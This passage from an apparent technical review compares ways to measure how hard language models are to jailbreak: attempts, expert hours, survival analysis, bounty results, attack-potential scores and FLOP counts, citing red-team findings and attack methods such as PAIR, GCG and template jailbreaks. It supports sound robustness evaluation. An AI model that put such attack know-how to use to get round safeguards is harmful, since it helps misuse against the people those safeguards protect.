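If one system's curve lies below another's at every k tested, that system is more robust against that attack over that range. In Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Fable 5 stay in the same order at all three values of k reported. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how many attempts the attacker can make, so a company worried about casual misuse and one worried about automated attacks could reasonably prefer different systems.

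As with any test item, a single k separates systems best when it makes the test neither too easy nor too hard. For the stronger version of Shade, 200 attempts is far too many. For the fixed benchmark, one attempt is too few, because percentages rounded to a tenth of a point then show little difference between systems. Raising k spreads the percentages out, but it adds no evidence if the testers calculate every point from the same runs. For Fable 5.1, the 0.1% at one attempt and the 1.0% at 15 attempts are based on the same five successes.

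Publishing a whole curve need not take more testing than publishing its endpoint, as long as testers record which attempt first succeeded on each request. The tests by He and colleagues stopped on each request at the first success, which saves calls but doesn't show whether the same attack would have worked again. Feng and colleagues made a fixed number of attempts on each request, so they could also distinguish a request where the attack succeeded once in 100 tries from one where it succeeded 90 times.

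## Hours of expert work as a measure

To measure how well a system resists skilled people, testers usually record how many hours those people need to build a working jailbreak. Human experts spend much of their time studying how the system reacts and deciding what to try next, so message counts are a poor measure of their effort. Counting attempts suits attacks that a program can repeat thousands of times.

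UK AISI bases its main comparisons of safeguards on hours of expert work. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, called this "a pretty rough metric" and said the institute was working on better ones. Developers have begun to describe their goals in similar terms. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any such model, and aims to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to find one. OpenAI does not quantify this goal, and expert hours are an obvious way to do so.

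### Starting and stopping the clock

A time to jailbreak means little without a description of the attackers. UK AISI's figures come from specialists whose team had spent two years attacking systems from most of the leading developers. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, but it has not measured this.

Reports also measure time differently. When Davies wrote that his team had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 for single questions within a few hours, he counted from when the testers got access. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives the hours of expert red-teaming spent developing the attack. These measures can differ a lot. For example, three experts working together for two hours use two hours of elapsed time but six hours of expert time. Neither measure includes the years the experts spent learning their craft or the tools they built for earlier tests.

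The stopping rule matters at least as much, because a stricter rule makes the same system appear to last longer. In the comparison behind its 40-fold figure, UK AISI stopped counting hours when an expert had a universal attack with a high rate of compliance. In its comparisons between providers and between kinds of request, the answers also had to meet its accuracy requirement for a strong universal jailbreak. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks.

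Testers can record several milestones instead of relying on a single rule for when to stop timing. UK AISI's team did this on Fable 5, recording separate times for single answers and multi-step tasks. The difference matters in cyberattacks. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that substantial help with an attack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each turn would face steeply rising effort and worse results. The time to the first harmful answer doesn't measure this difficulty.

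### UK AISI's breaking times

The table shows three comparisons by UK AISI. The times in the last two rows are round figures from Davies's talk.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same system | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
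| Recent systems from two providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

The two times in the first row measure different kinds of work. The expert broke the earlier system by finding and applying a publicly known attack, but had to invent a new universal jailbreak for the later one. If nobody had published that attack, breaking the earlier system would presumably have taken longer than ten minutes. The 40-fold gap therefore partly reflects the difference between looking up a method and inventing one. It still points to real progress, since an expert with access to the public attacks needed hours to break the later system.

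The UK government announced this result as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The figure comes from one test on each of two systems, in one of the most heavily defended domains, so it does not establish the general trend that the wording suggests. UK AISI also states that its report is not meant to compare specific models or developers.

The second row may be the most useful for making sense of conflicting claims. Davies uses the gap between kinds of request to explain why a system can look robust in its developer's system card while people on social media quickly post harmful output from it. UK AISI adds that a category of request with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because blocking it harms ordinary users less.

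The 2026 figures are for cyber safeguards. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then made several changes, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the system before those changes, and nobody has published a time for the system after them.

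UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them after each report. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and they appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public cyber benchmarks. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

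These results don't show that progress has stopped since the seven-hour test, because that test concerned biological misuse and the testers of GPT-5.6 had unusually detailed information about the safeguards. If OpenAI had published the hours each round took, readers could have seen whether the repairs made the system harder to break. An increase from two hours to four and then nine would suggest that the repairs were blocking whole families of attack, while two hours in every round would suggest that each repair blocked only the attack that prompted it.

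### Breaking times as survival data

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they study how long patients live after a treatment. Some patients are still alive when the study ends, so the researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such data. In red teaming, a system "survives" until a red-teamer finds a jailbreak that meets the stopping rule.

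Let T be the time that a randomly chosen red-teamer from some group would need to break the system. The survival function S(t) = Pr(T > t) is the chance that the system is still unbroken after t hours of that person's work. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which breaks occur among red-teamers who have not yet succeeded. For a short interval Δ,

h(t) ≈ Pr(break between t and t + Δ, given no break by t) / Δ.

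It is the continuous version of the h(k) used for repeated attempts, with hours in place of tries. If the hazard is a constant λ, then

S(t) = e^(−λt),

and the average breaking time is 1/λ. A hazard of 0.1 per hour means an average of ten hours and a median of about seven. As with repeated attempts, learning pushes the hazard up. It falls if red-teamers try their best ideas first, or if the less skilled members of the group are the ones still working.

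A breaking time is right-censored if the red-teamer stopped before succeeding. Suppose five red-teamers attack the same system separately. Ana breaks it after two hours, Ben after five and Dev after 12. Carla runs out of time after six hours and Eve after 20, so we know only that Carla's breaking time is more than six hours and Eve's is more than 20.

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(t) from such data by looking at each moment when someone succeeds. If nᵢ red-teamers were still working just before time tᵢ and dᵢ of them succeeded at that time, the estimate is

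Ŝ(t) = the product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all breaking times tᵢ up to t.

| Hours | What happens | Still working just before | Factor | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ana succeeds | 5 | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Ben succeeds | 4 | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 6 | Carla runs out of time | 3 | none | 0.60 |
| 12 | Dev succeeds | 2 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 20 | Eve runs out of time | 1 | none | 0.30 |

The calculation includes Carla among those still working at two and five hours, then removes her without recording a success. The estimated median breaking time is 12 hours, when the curve first falls to half or below.

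Two common shortcuts give much lower estimates. Leaving out Carla and Eve, who found the system hardest to break, gives a median of five hours. Treating their stopping times as breaking times gives six. Both errors tend to grow as systems improve and more red-teamers run out of time, so the shortcuts understate the progress that the test is meant to measure.

Five people is still a very small sample. The standard 95% interval for the share of such red-teamers who would still be unsuccessful after 12 hours runs from about 1% to 72%. If red-teamers who had not yet succeeded were equally likely to do so in any hour, the estimate would be three breaks in 45 hours of work, or one per 15 hours, but the interval for the average time to a break would still run from about five to 73 hours.

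Kaplan–Meier also assumes that people who stop would have had the same chance of succeeding later as those who carry on. A time limit set in advance usually satisfies this. If Carla instead gave up because nothing was working, she would probably have needed more time to succeed than the people who carried on, and the estimate makes the system look weaker than it is.

The curve for one red-teamer also gives the risk from a group. If k people work independently, the chance that none has succeeded by time t is S(t)^k. In the example, one red-teamer has a 40% chance of breaking the system within five hours, but with five red-teamers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. A report that gives "five hours" without the number of red-teamers therefore leaves out much of the attackers' effort.

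### Single trials and long bounties

UK AISI's times are mostly single observations, and survival analysis shows how little one observation can establish. Suppose that two systems are equally robust and have the same constant hazard. In one test of each, the chance that a particular one lasts at least r times as long as the other is

1 / (1 + r).

If two systems were equally robust, a particular one would take at least 40 times as long to jailbreak as the other in about 2.4% of comparisons, and either one would in about 4.9%. Luck alone would therefore rarely produce the gap between the ten-minute and seven-hour systems. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from just over 1 to about 1,600. The tenfold difference between providers is weaker evidence of a real difference in robustness, because two equally robust systems would differ by at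 least that much in about 18% of comparisons.

A practised team's times may vary less than a constant hazard implies, which would make the observed ratios more reliable. The later system also required a new kind of attack, which is further evidence that it was harder to break. But UK AISI presents the pair as an example, and people tend to choose examples that show a clear contrast. The evidence is much stronger for the later system being harder to break than for the figure of 40.

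Bounty programmes have the opposite problem, because they involve many hours of work but produce few or no breaks. In one programme for its constitutional classifiers, Anthropic gave independent jailbreakers ten forbidden queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. To win the $15,000 reward, a participant had to get detailed answers to all ten from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a single jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and VentureBeat reports that none succeeded.

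Every time in this programme is right-censored, but the result still limits how high the hazard can plausibly be. With a constant hazard λ, the chance of no break in H hours is e^(−λH). Setting this to 5% gives

λ ≈ 3/H.

For attackers like these, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak suggest a hazard of at most about one per 1,000 hours. The later Anthropic test, which found none in 1,700 hours, gives a limit of about one per 570 hours. This limit is looser only because the attackers spent less time on the test, so it does not show that the later safeguards were weaker. Lower bounds in money have the same weakness, since a system may survive only because the attackers had a small budget.

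The calculation also treats one person working for 3,000 hours as equivalent to 3,000 people working for one hour each. Participants in the first programme averaged about 16 hours. If finding a universal jailbreak takes one person 100 hours of study, a patient specialist would find one, but a crowd of people who mostly give up after 16 hours might never do so. Bounty participants can leave whenever they like, and those making no progress are the most likely to leave.

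A public challenge in February 2025 ended differently, with one team using a universal jailbreak to pass all eight levels. Each level had a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with Claude over eight days, or nearly 900 each on average. Four teams, including the one with the universal jailbreak, earned a total of $55,000.

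Anthropic's system withstood attack for two months in one programme and for about a week at most in another. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first programme tested a prototype and participants had to get the system to answer ten queries instead of eight. Still, they show that one group's failure to break a system is a poor predictor of whether another group will fail. Davies says that experts at UK AISI also found attacks on constitutional classifiers, the same kind of safeguard, and worked with Anthropic to fix the vulnerabilities.

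Anthropic reports that the first generation of these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. No formula converts that rate into hours of expert work. A persistent attacker may succeed occasionally without finding a universal jailbreak, which in the bounty had to work on all ten queries.

### Safe ratings and attack potential

Burglary ratings for safes avoid some of these problems because they count only net working time and fix the conditions of the attack in advance. Jailbreak testers could copy most of this, for example by logging active work separately from waiting and giving every team the same documents about the safeguards.

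The comparison with safes fails because a jailbreak can be reused. A burglar has to cut open each safe separately, usually before a guard or the police arrive, so 30 minutes of resistance can be enough. An attacker can develop a universal jailbreak without that time pressure, then use it again or pass it on. Seven hours of resistance therefore delays only the first use of the jailbreak. After that, protection depends on how quickly the provider detects the jailbreak and how well the attacker keeps it secret.

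The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, use a broader measure called attack potential. An evaluator scores an attack on five factors and adds up the points. The table shows some of the point values from the standard's general manual for evaluators.

| Factor | Lowest value | Intermediate values | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | up to a day: 0 | a week: 1; two weeks: 2; a month: 4; two months: 7 | over six months: 19 |
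| Expertise | layman: 0 | proficient: 3; expert: 6 | several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | critical: 11 |
| Access | unlimited: 0 | easy: 1; moderate: 4 | difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | several kinds of bespoke equipment: 9 |

An attack scores 19 points if it requires an expert (6), two weeks (2), restricted documents (3), moderately difficult access (4) and specialised equipment (4). Scores of 0 to 9 count as basic, 10 to 13 as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, 20 to 24 as high, and 25 or more as beyond high. The lowest-scoring successful attack determines a product's rating, so a product resists attackers of moderate potential only if every successful attack against it scores at least 20.

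This scale has a severe floor effect when applied unchanged to jailbreaks. An expert who breaks a system in seven hours using public knowledge, an ordinary account and a laptop scores 6 points, all for expertise. A layman who applies a published attack in ten minutes scores 0. Both attacks rate as basic, and even two weeks of the expert's time would raise the total only to 8. The designers had in mind products that resist attack for months, but AI testers would need a scale that distinguishes minutes, hours and days.

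The structure would be more useful than the numbers. It separates expertise from time, so it would distinguish seven hours of a specialist's work from seven hours of a beginner's. It can also include account bans, which make access harder. The European Union's guide for smartcards goes further and scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. A universal jailbreak would typically score high for discovery and very low for reuse, which a single number of hours can't show.

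Adding the points up is harder to justify. The table assigns 6 points to an expert's skill and 7 to two months of work, which implies that attackers can trade one for the other at roughly that rate. These values are conventions, not measurements. Someone who lacks the necessary skill may fail however long they work, and a published jailbreak can quickly make that skill unnecessary. Evaluators should therefore publish the five values along with the total.

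### Experience, known attacks and access

Most published times come from one institute's team. Using the same people makes the times easier to compare, but the times also reflect that team's particular strengths. A system whose weakness suits another team's methods would look more robust than it is. Having several teams attack each system separately would help, but it would take several times as many experts, who are already scarce.

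Even one team's skill changes over time. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has developed more sophisticated attacks. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI describes outside red-teamers who carry knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next. If a team becomes twice as fast while a developer makes its system twice as hard to break, the measured time stays the same. This suggests that hours tend to understate improvements in safeguards, at least where the team's experience applies to the new system.

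Testers could correct for this with a reference system that never changes. Suppose newly recruited experts needed four hours to break the reference system last year, and this year's recruits need two. If this year's recruits need six hours to break a new system, it is three times as hard to break as the reference. Comparing those six hours with last year's four would suggest it is only 1.5 times as hard. The recruits must not already know a jailbreak for the reference system, and the developer has to keep an old system running with its old safeguards, so a developer could organise this comparison more easily than an outside institute could.

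Known attacks change the measured time more sharply, because a jailbreak that took seven hours to invent may take minutes to apply once somebody publishes it, as in the ten-minute test. The shorter time is accurate until the developer blocks the attack, since real attackers can look it up too. The time needed to find a new attack shows how much protection would remain once the known attack is blocked. Testers should measure both times, first with a fixed library of known attacks and then by requiring a new one.

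The testers' special access probably reduces the hours they need. For tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off certain protections and enforcement so the team could test parts of the system separately. For GPT-5.6, the testers could see the exact wording of the policy and, in real time, how the classifiers labelled their messages. An outsider has to infer the policy and the labels from refusals while trying to avoid an account ban.

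This bias is fairly harmless in deciding whether a system is safe to release, because it errs on the side of caution. It causes more trouble in comparisons between developers. A developer that gives testers special access to its safeguards will tend to get a shorter breaking time than an equally well-defended rival that offers only an ordinary account, so publishing raw hours could discourage openness. Testing with a second team that has ordinary accounts and faces normal enforcement would show how much the special access helped. That team's time may still differ from the time a criminal needs, because real attackers may have their own advantages, such as more people and no deadline.

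Automation can also replace expert hours, as AISI showed in February 2026 with a program that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

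## Computing power as a measure of attacker effort

When a program carries out the attack, testers can measure the attacker's effort by the computing power the program uses. This measure has a precedent in classical computer security, the work factor, which is the amount of work an attacker needs to get past a protection. Anyone with unlimited time could guess any password, so a password's strength depends on how long it takes to guess. There are about 457,000 possible passwords of four lower-case letters and about 209 billion (26⁸) of eight, so the longer password has a work factor about 457,000 times higher.

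The work factor is harder to calculate when an attack isn't systematic guessing. Smith (2012) reviewed a well-known list of security principles from 1975, which expressed doubt that the idea suited computers. Attackers at the time often got in through flaws they had found without systematic trial and error. Most analysts have since accepted the idea, but Smith warns that work factors for different kinds of weakness are often hard to compare. For example, guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server both involve trial and error but take very different kinds of effort.

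Jailbreaks raise both problems. Nobody knows how many prompts would break a given system, so testers can't calculate its work factor from its design. They can only measure how much effort particular attacks take. The lowest effort they measure is an upper limit on the system's work factor, since somebody may later find an attack that takes less.

### Counting operations

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the effort behind an attack in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs to run a language model. In their example, two models receive a request for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt, and the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% over ten attempts, although the second took ten times the effort.

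Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about

C ≈ 2NL

A language model uses about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter to generate each token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore uses about 3.5 trillion FLOPs, or 3.5 TFLOPs, to write a 250-token answer.

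One step of an attack can involve three models: the target, the judge and, in some attacks, another model that writes the next prompt. The cost of a step is the sum of the three:

c = 2N(target)L(target) + 2N(judge)L(judge) + 2N(attacker)L(attacker).

An attack that uses ready-made templates has no attacker model, so the last term is zero. A gradient-based attack, which uses the target's internal calculations to guide its search, adds the equivalent of about 131 extra passes through the target at every step.

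Testers then allow the attack λ steps on each request. The risk R(λ) is the share of requests that break within those steps, which is the same as ASR@k with k = λ. The average compute per request is

C̄(λ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (cost of steps 1 to min(λ, tᵢ) on request i),

where n is the number of requests and tᵢ is the step at which request i first breaks. A request stops adding cost once it has broken. Plotting R against C̄ as λ increases gives the risk-compute curve.

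Suppose that every step costs 5 TFLOPs and that three of four requests break, at steps 1, 2 and 4.

| Steps allowed | Risk | Average compute (TFLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5 |
| 2 | 50% | 8.75 |
| 4 | 75% | 13.75 |
| 10 | 75% | 21.25 |

Ehghaghi and colleagues reduce the curve to two numbers. The first, the compute to 50% risk (C@0.5), is the average compute at the smallest tested λ for which R is at least 0.5. In the example it is 8.75 TFLOPs. If the attack never reaches 50%, they record C@0.5 as infinite. Since they stopped after ten steps, such a result is right-censored, meaning the true value could be finite but beyond the range they tested.

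The other number, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the total compute:

AE = (1/C̄max) ∫ R dC̄.

In the example, the area is about 10.2 and the efficiency is about 0.48. The efficiency is the average risk along the curve and has no unit, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they can't come from this formula alone. Where the tables allow a check, the published values are close to the final success rate divided by the total compute. Under either calculation, a higher value means that the attacker achieves more with the same computing power.

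FLOPs have some clear advantages as a unit. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the choice of processor and software can change an attack's running time by orders of magnitude without making the attack harder. FLOPs also put gradient calculations, calls to an attacker model and calls to a judge on one scale. Anyone who knows the hardware and the contract terms can convert the total into energy, processor hours or money.

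The count still depends somewhat on software, though, because a program that stores and reuses earlier calculations performs fewer operations. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) counted FLOPs in much the same way a year earlier in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, and they state that some of their totals assume no such reuse. Figures from two studies can be compared only if both studies make the same assumption about reuse.

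### Results for ten small models

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They used three attacks: JailBroken, which applies templates; PAIR, which uses an attacker model; and GCG, which uses gradients. Each attack ran for up to ten steps on each of 200 HarmBench requests, and they repeated every test with ten random seeds. The table gives results for eight of the models. "SafeRL" is a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, and the four Tulu 3 models are successive training stages of one model.

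| Model | PAIR: success in 10 steps | PAIR: TFLOPs to 50% | JailBroken: success in 10 steps | JailBroken: TFLOPs to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97% | 33.9 | 98% | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97% | 38.9 | 94% | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98% | 31.3 | 86% | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 75% | 44.8 | 83% | 24.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 100% | 11.2 | 100% | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, SFT | 42% | not reached | 50% | 52.4 |
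| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 75% | 79.9 | 67% | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, RLVR | 79% | 72.4 | 90% | 25.7 |

Attack success rates barely distinguish Qwen2.5 3B from Qwen2.5 7B, because both rates are near the maximum. But the 7B model took 15% more compute to break with PAIR and 70% more with JailBroken.

Some of that difference has nothing to do with safeguards. The 7B model has more than twice as many parameters, so each answer takes more than twice as much computation to produce, whether or not it is a refusal. For a 250-token answer, the difference is about 2 TFLOPs. Two or three steps would account for the whole 5-TFLOP gap under PAIR. The gap under JailBroken is 9.4 TFLOPs, so it probably also reflects some extra resistance.

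The same problem affects the paper's most striking result on model size. With GCG, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold between the 0.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, but the model also grew about 15-fold. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is harder to break. Dividing the total compute by the compute used per step would remove most of the effect of size and make the models easier to compare.

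Qwen3 4B and its SafeRL version allow a cleaner comparison because they are the same size. JailBroken succeeded on 86% of requests to the original and 83% to SafeRL, and it needed about 16% more compute to reach a 50% success rate on SafeRL. The extra training helped much more against PAIR. But it made the model weaker against GCG, which never reached 50% on the original but reached it on SafeRL at 189 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL's training covered attacks written in ordinary language, while GCG's prompts look quite different.

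### Training stages and kinds of harm

The Tulu 3 models are also all the same size. The base model is trained only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program confirms are correct.

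Robustness rose and then fell across these stages. JailBroken needed 9.2 TFLOPs to reach a 50% success rate on the base model, 52.4 after SFT, 40.9 after DPO and 25.7 after RLVR. A developer who tested the model after SFT and released it after RLVR would overestimate the compute an attacker needs by about a factor of two. Ranking the stages by success rate gives the same order, so compute adds only a sense of scale here.

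The figure of 52.4 is also fragile. JailBroken's average success rate on the SFT model only just reached 50% after all ten steps, and a slightly lower rate would have been recorded as "not reached". On a second set of 100 requests, from JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded 58% of the time on both the DPO and RLVR models, but took 483 TFLOPs to reach 50% on one and 494 on the other. This difference could easily be chance, since the margins of error are about 24 and 20 TFLOPs, though Ehghaghi and colleagues treat it as notable.

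The compute needed also varied by type of request within a single model. On SafeRL, JailBroken needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% on harassment and bullying requests as on cybercrime requests. JailbreakBench, which uses different categories, showed a roughly threefold spread. SafeRL's extra training even made the attack more efficient on cybercrime and illegal activities, so the average obscures a loss of protection in areas that matter. The researchers suspect that safety training data covers some kinds of harm much better than others. Requests in some categories may also be milder, a caveat that applies to any comparison of success rates across categories.

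Model rankings agreed closely between the two benchmarks, with rank correlations of at least 0.91, although some requests appear in both. Agreement between benchmarks can't reveal errors that affect both, and the judge is a likely source of such errors because it received the attack's latest prompt rather than the original request. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR started with a request about pirating files without getting caught. By the tenth step, it had rewritten the request into a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge marked the harmless answer as a success.

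A false alarm distorts a risk-compute curve by counting a failed response as a success and by ending the attack early, which lowers the recorded compute. If an attack never worked, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of failed responses would still report success on about 40% of requests within just ten steps.

Several of the reported totals also seem too low. The judge has 8 billion parameters, and the paper gives its average input as roughly 2,000 tokens, so each verdict alone should take about 32 TFLOPs, which is more than those totals. The absolute figures are therefore doubtful, and so are the exact ratios between models, since a larger fixed amount of compute per step would shrink them. The order of models of the same size is more trustworthy.

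All of these attacks need very little computing power in practice. Running JailBroken or PAIR on 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on a single graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. GCG took about one to three minutes per request. The measured difference between 13.4 and 22.8 TFLOPs would not deter any attacker.

### How success rises with compute

A fitted curve can describe an attack more fully than the compute to a single threshold. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, ran four types of attack on several families and sizes of model and fitted a saturating exponential to success as a function of FLOPs. In its simplest form, such a curve is

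S(C) = S_max(1 − e^(−C/C₀)).

S_max is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute increases, and C₀ sets how quickly it approaches. Each additional C₀ of compute closes about 63% of the remaining gap. With a ceiling of 80% and a C₀ of 100 TFLOPs, the success rate is about 51% at 100 TFLOPs, 69% at 200 and 79% at 400. A safeguard that lowers S_max makes the attack fail on some requests regardless of compute, while one that raises C₀ only delays the attacker.

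The ceiling also distinguishes this curve from the power law that Feng and colleagues fitted to repeated attempts, because the power law keeps rising slowly towards 100%.

On leading systems, most successes seem to come early. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used TAP, an attack that refines its prompts step by step. Of its 477 successes on Claude Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, as did 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. By the third step, the gains had dropped sharply. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1, the newest model, did no refining and used the least computing power of any attack in the study. Some of this early success is expected because the easiest requests break first, but it still means that an attacker who uses ten times as much computing power on refinement may gain little.

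Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, found steadier returns. The success rate rose smoothly as attackers used more compute, even against models trained on examples of attacks. On every model studied, attackers gained from extra compute faster than defenders gained from this training, although the researchers think that larger models trained this way might eventually give defenders the advantage.

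Studies also disagree about which attacks use compute most efficiently. Wang and colleagues found that attacks that rewrite prompts were generally more efficient than those based on mathematical optimisation, and that misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other harmful content. Boreiko and colleagues instead found that an optimisation attack called PRS had the best success rate for its compute. It succeeded on 89% of requests on average, compared with 13% for PAIR, which rewrites prompts. But PRS starts from a prompt prepared by its designers, and the compute count excludes that work.

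### Jailbreaks that cost almost nothing

That omission is the most serious weakness of FLOPs as a measure. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that someone who copies a working jailbreak from a public list carries out a "zero-FLOPs attack". The copier still has to run the target model, but uses no compute to search for a jailbreak. As with expert hours, the measured effort can drop sharply as soon as somebody posts a jailbreak online.

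They reply that ready-made jailbreaks don't stay useful for long, because developers are likely to block them in newer models. This is plausible for a hosted system whose provider watches for known attacks, but less convincing for models without such protection. The eight fixed templates that He and colleagues tested date from 2024, yet they succeeded on 89.5% and 83.5% of requests to OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which came out in 2025. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the templates succeeded on the first call for 62% of requests.

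The problem also affects the results of Ehghaghi and colleagues. JailBroken needed the least compute to reach 50% risk on each of the nine models tested against all three attacks, and its templates date from 2023. The recorded compute includes using those templates but not the human ingenuity that went into writing them.

### Hidden costs and unequal exposure

Counting FLOPs requires knowing the number of parameters, which developers of closed models generally keep secret. As He and colleagues note, outsiders can only estimate how much computation a closed system does for each answer. Extra filters and hidden reasoning make the estimate even less certain. This is mainly a problem for independent testers, because a developer can count its own system's operations.

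He and colleagues also object that equal amounts of compute can carry very different risks of detection. Suppose one attacker uses 500 TFLOPs to perfect a prompt on a downloaded model, then sends it once to a hosted system. Another sends the hosted system 100 messages that take 5 TFLOPs each. Their totals are nearly the same, but the provider has 100 chances to notice the second attacker and only one to notice the first.

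Attacks are less effective when the search is run on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG prompts on one open-weight model and tried them on another. The prompts worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests, and success soon levelled off as more compute went into the search. An attacker who wants to stay hidden may therefore have to accept a lower success rate.

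Attackers using the same amount of compute can also differ in skill. Two attacker models of the same size use the same number of FLOPs per token, but the newer one may write much better prompts. Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable models are better attackers. The compute needed to break an unchanged system should therefore fall as attacker models improve, so a FLOP count is hard to interpret without the name and version of the attacker model.

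### Whether a higher cost is real protection

Researchers disagree about whether making attacks require more computing power counts as robustness. Boreiko and colleagues used 50 requests to Llama 2 7B to test two filters that block unnatural-looking text, one based on counts of word pairs and the other on a language model. Attacks adapted to each filter succeeded on 62% of requests in both cases, but the median attack used 5.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs against the first filter and 2.3 × 10¹⁷ against the second, about 4.5 times as much.

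The second filter is clearly better when judged by work factor. But Boreiko and colleagues argue that it creates a false sense of robustness, because a tester with a limited budget would find fewer jailbreaks and conclude that the system was safer. Ehghaghi and colleagues disagree, arguing that defenders should aim to make attacks require more effort than realistic attackers can manage, rather than to stop every attack.

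Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on the attacker's resources. A 4.5-fold increase in the computing power needed for an attack protects a system only if some attackers don't have that much and have no easier method. Passwords meet these conditions fairly well, because each extra letter multiplies the work of guessing by 26. AI safeguards have no comparable protection, so a better jailbreak technique could quickly cancel a 4.5-fold increase.

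### Where compute is the right unit

Compute is most useful for comparing automated attacks on open-weight models. The number of parameters is public, the attacker runs the target and supplies all the compute, and no provider can ban an account or limit calls. A jailbreak may not be the attack that needs the least compute, since users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Testers can measure retraining in FLOPs too and report whichever method needs fewer.

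Compute also suits comparisons of one model before and after a change in training, as with Tulu 3, because the compute needed to run the model stays the same. For a hosted system, a developer could report compute alongside the number of calls to the target, to show how much searching an attack needs and how much of it the provider could observe. When people do most of the work of an attack, expert hours remain the better measure.

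A model's headline figure should come from the successful attack that needs the least compute. GCG needed 521 TFLOPs to reach a 50% success rate on Tulu 3 after DPO, but JailBroken needed 41. A developer who tested only GCG would overstate the model's work factor almost 13-fold.

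## The price of finding a working jailbreak

Expert time and computing power both cost money, so a price can combine them in one unit. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Stuart Schechter (2002) proposed price as the main measure of a product's security. Schechter's "cost to break" is the lowest cost at which anyone could expect to find and exploit a flaw in the product. Customers had no good way to compare the security of rival software, so developers gained little by investing in it. A dollar figure would let developers compete on security.

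Cryptographers already estimated the cost of breaking a code by pricing the best known method on the cheapest equipment. There is no agreed best method for attacking ordinary software, so Schechter wanted to find the cost of discovering a flaw by paying people to look for them.

A price is easy to compare with what an attacker stands to gain. In Schechter's example, a system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief who only wants money, provided the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. This condition rarely holds for universal jailbreaks, because an attacker can reuse them. A group that paid $14,000 for one and used it for 1,000 tasks would have paid $14 a task.

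### What a market for flaws needs

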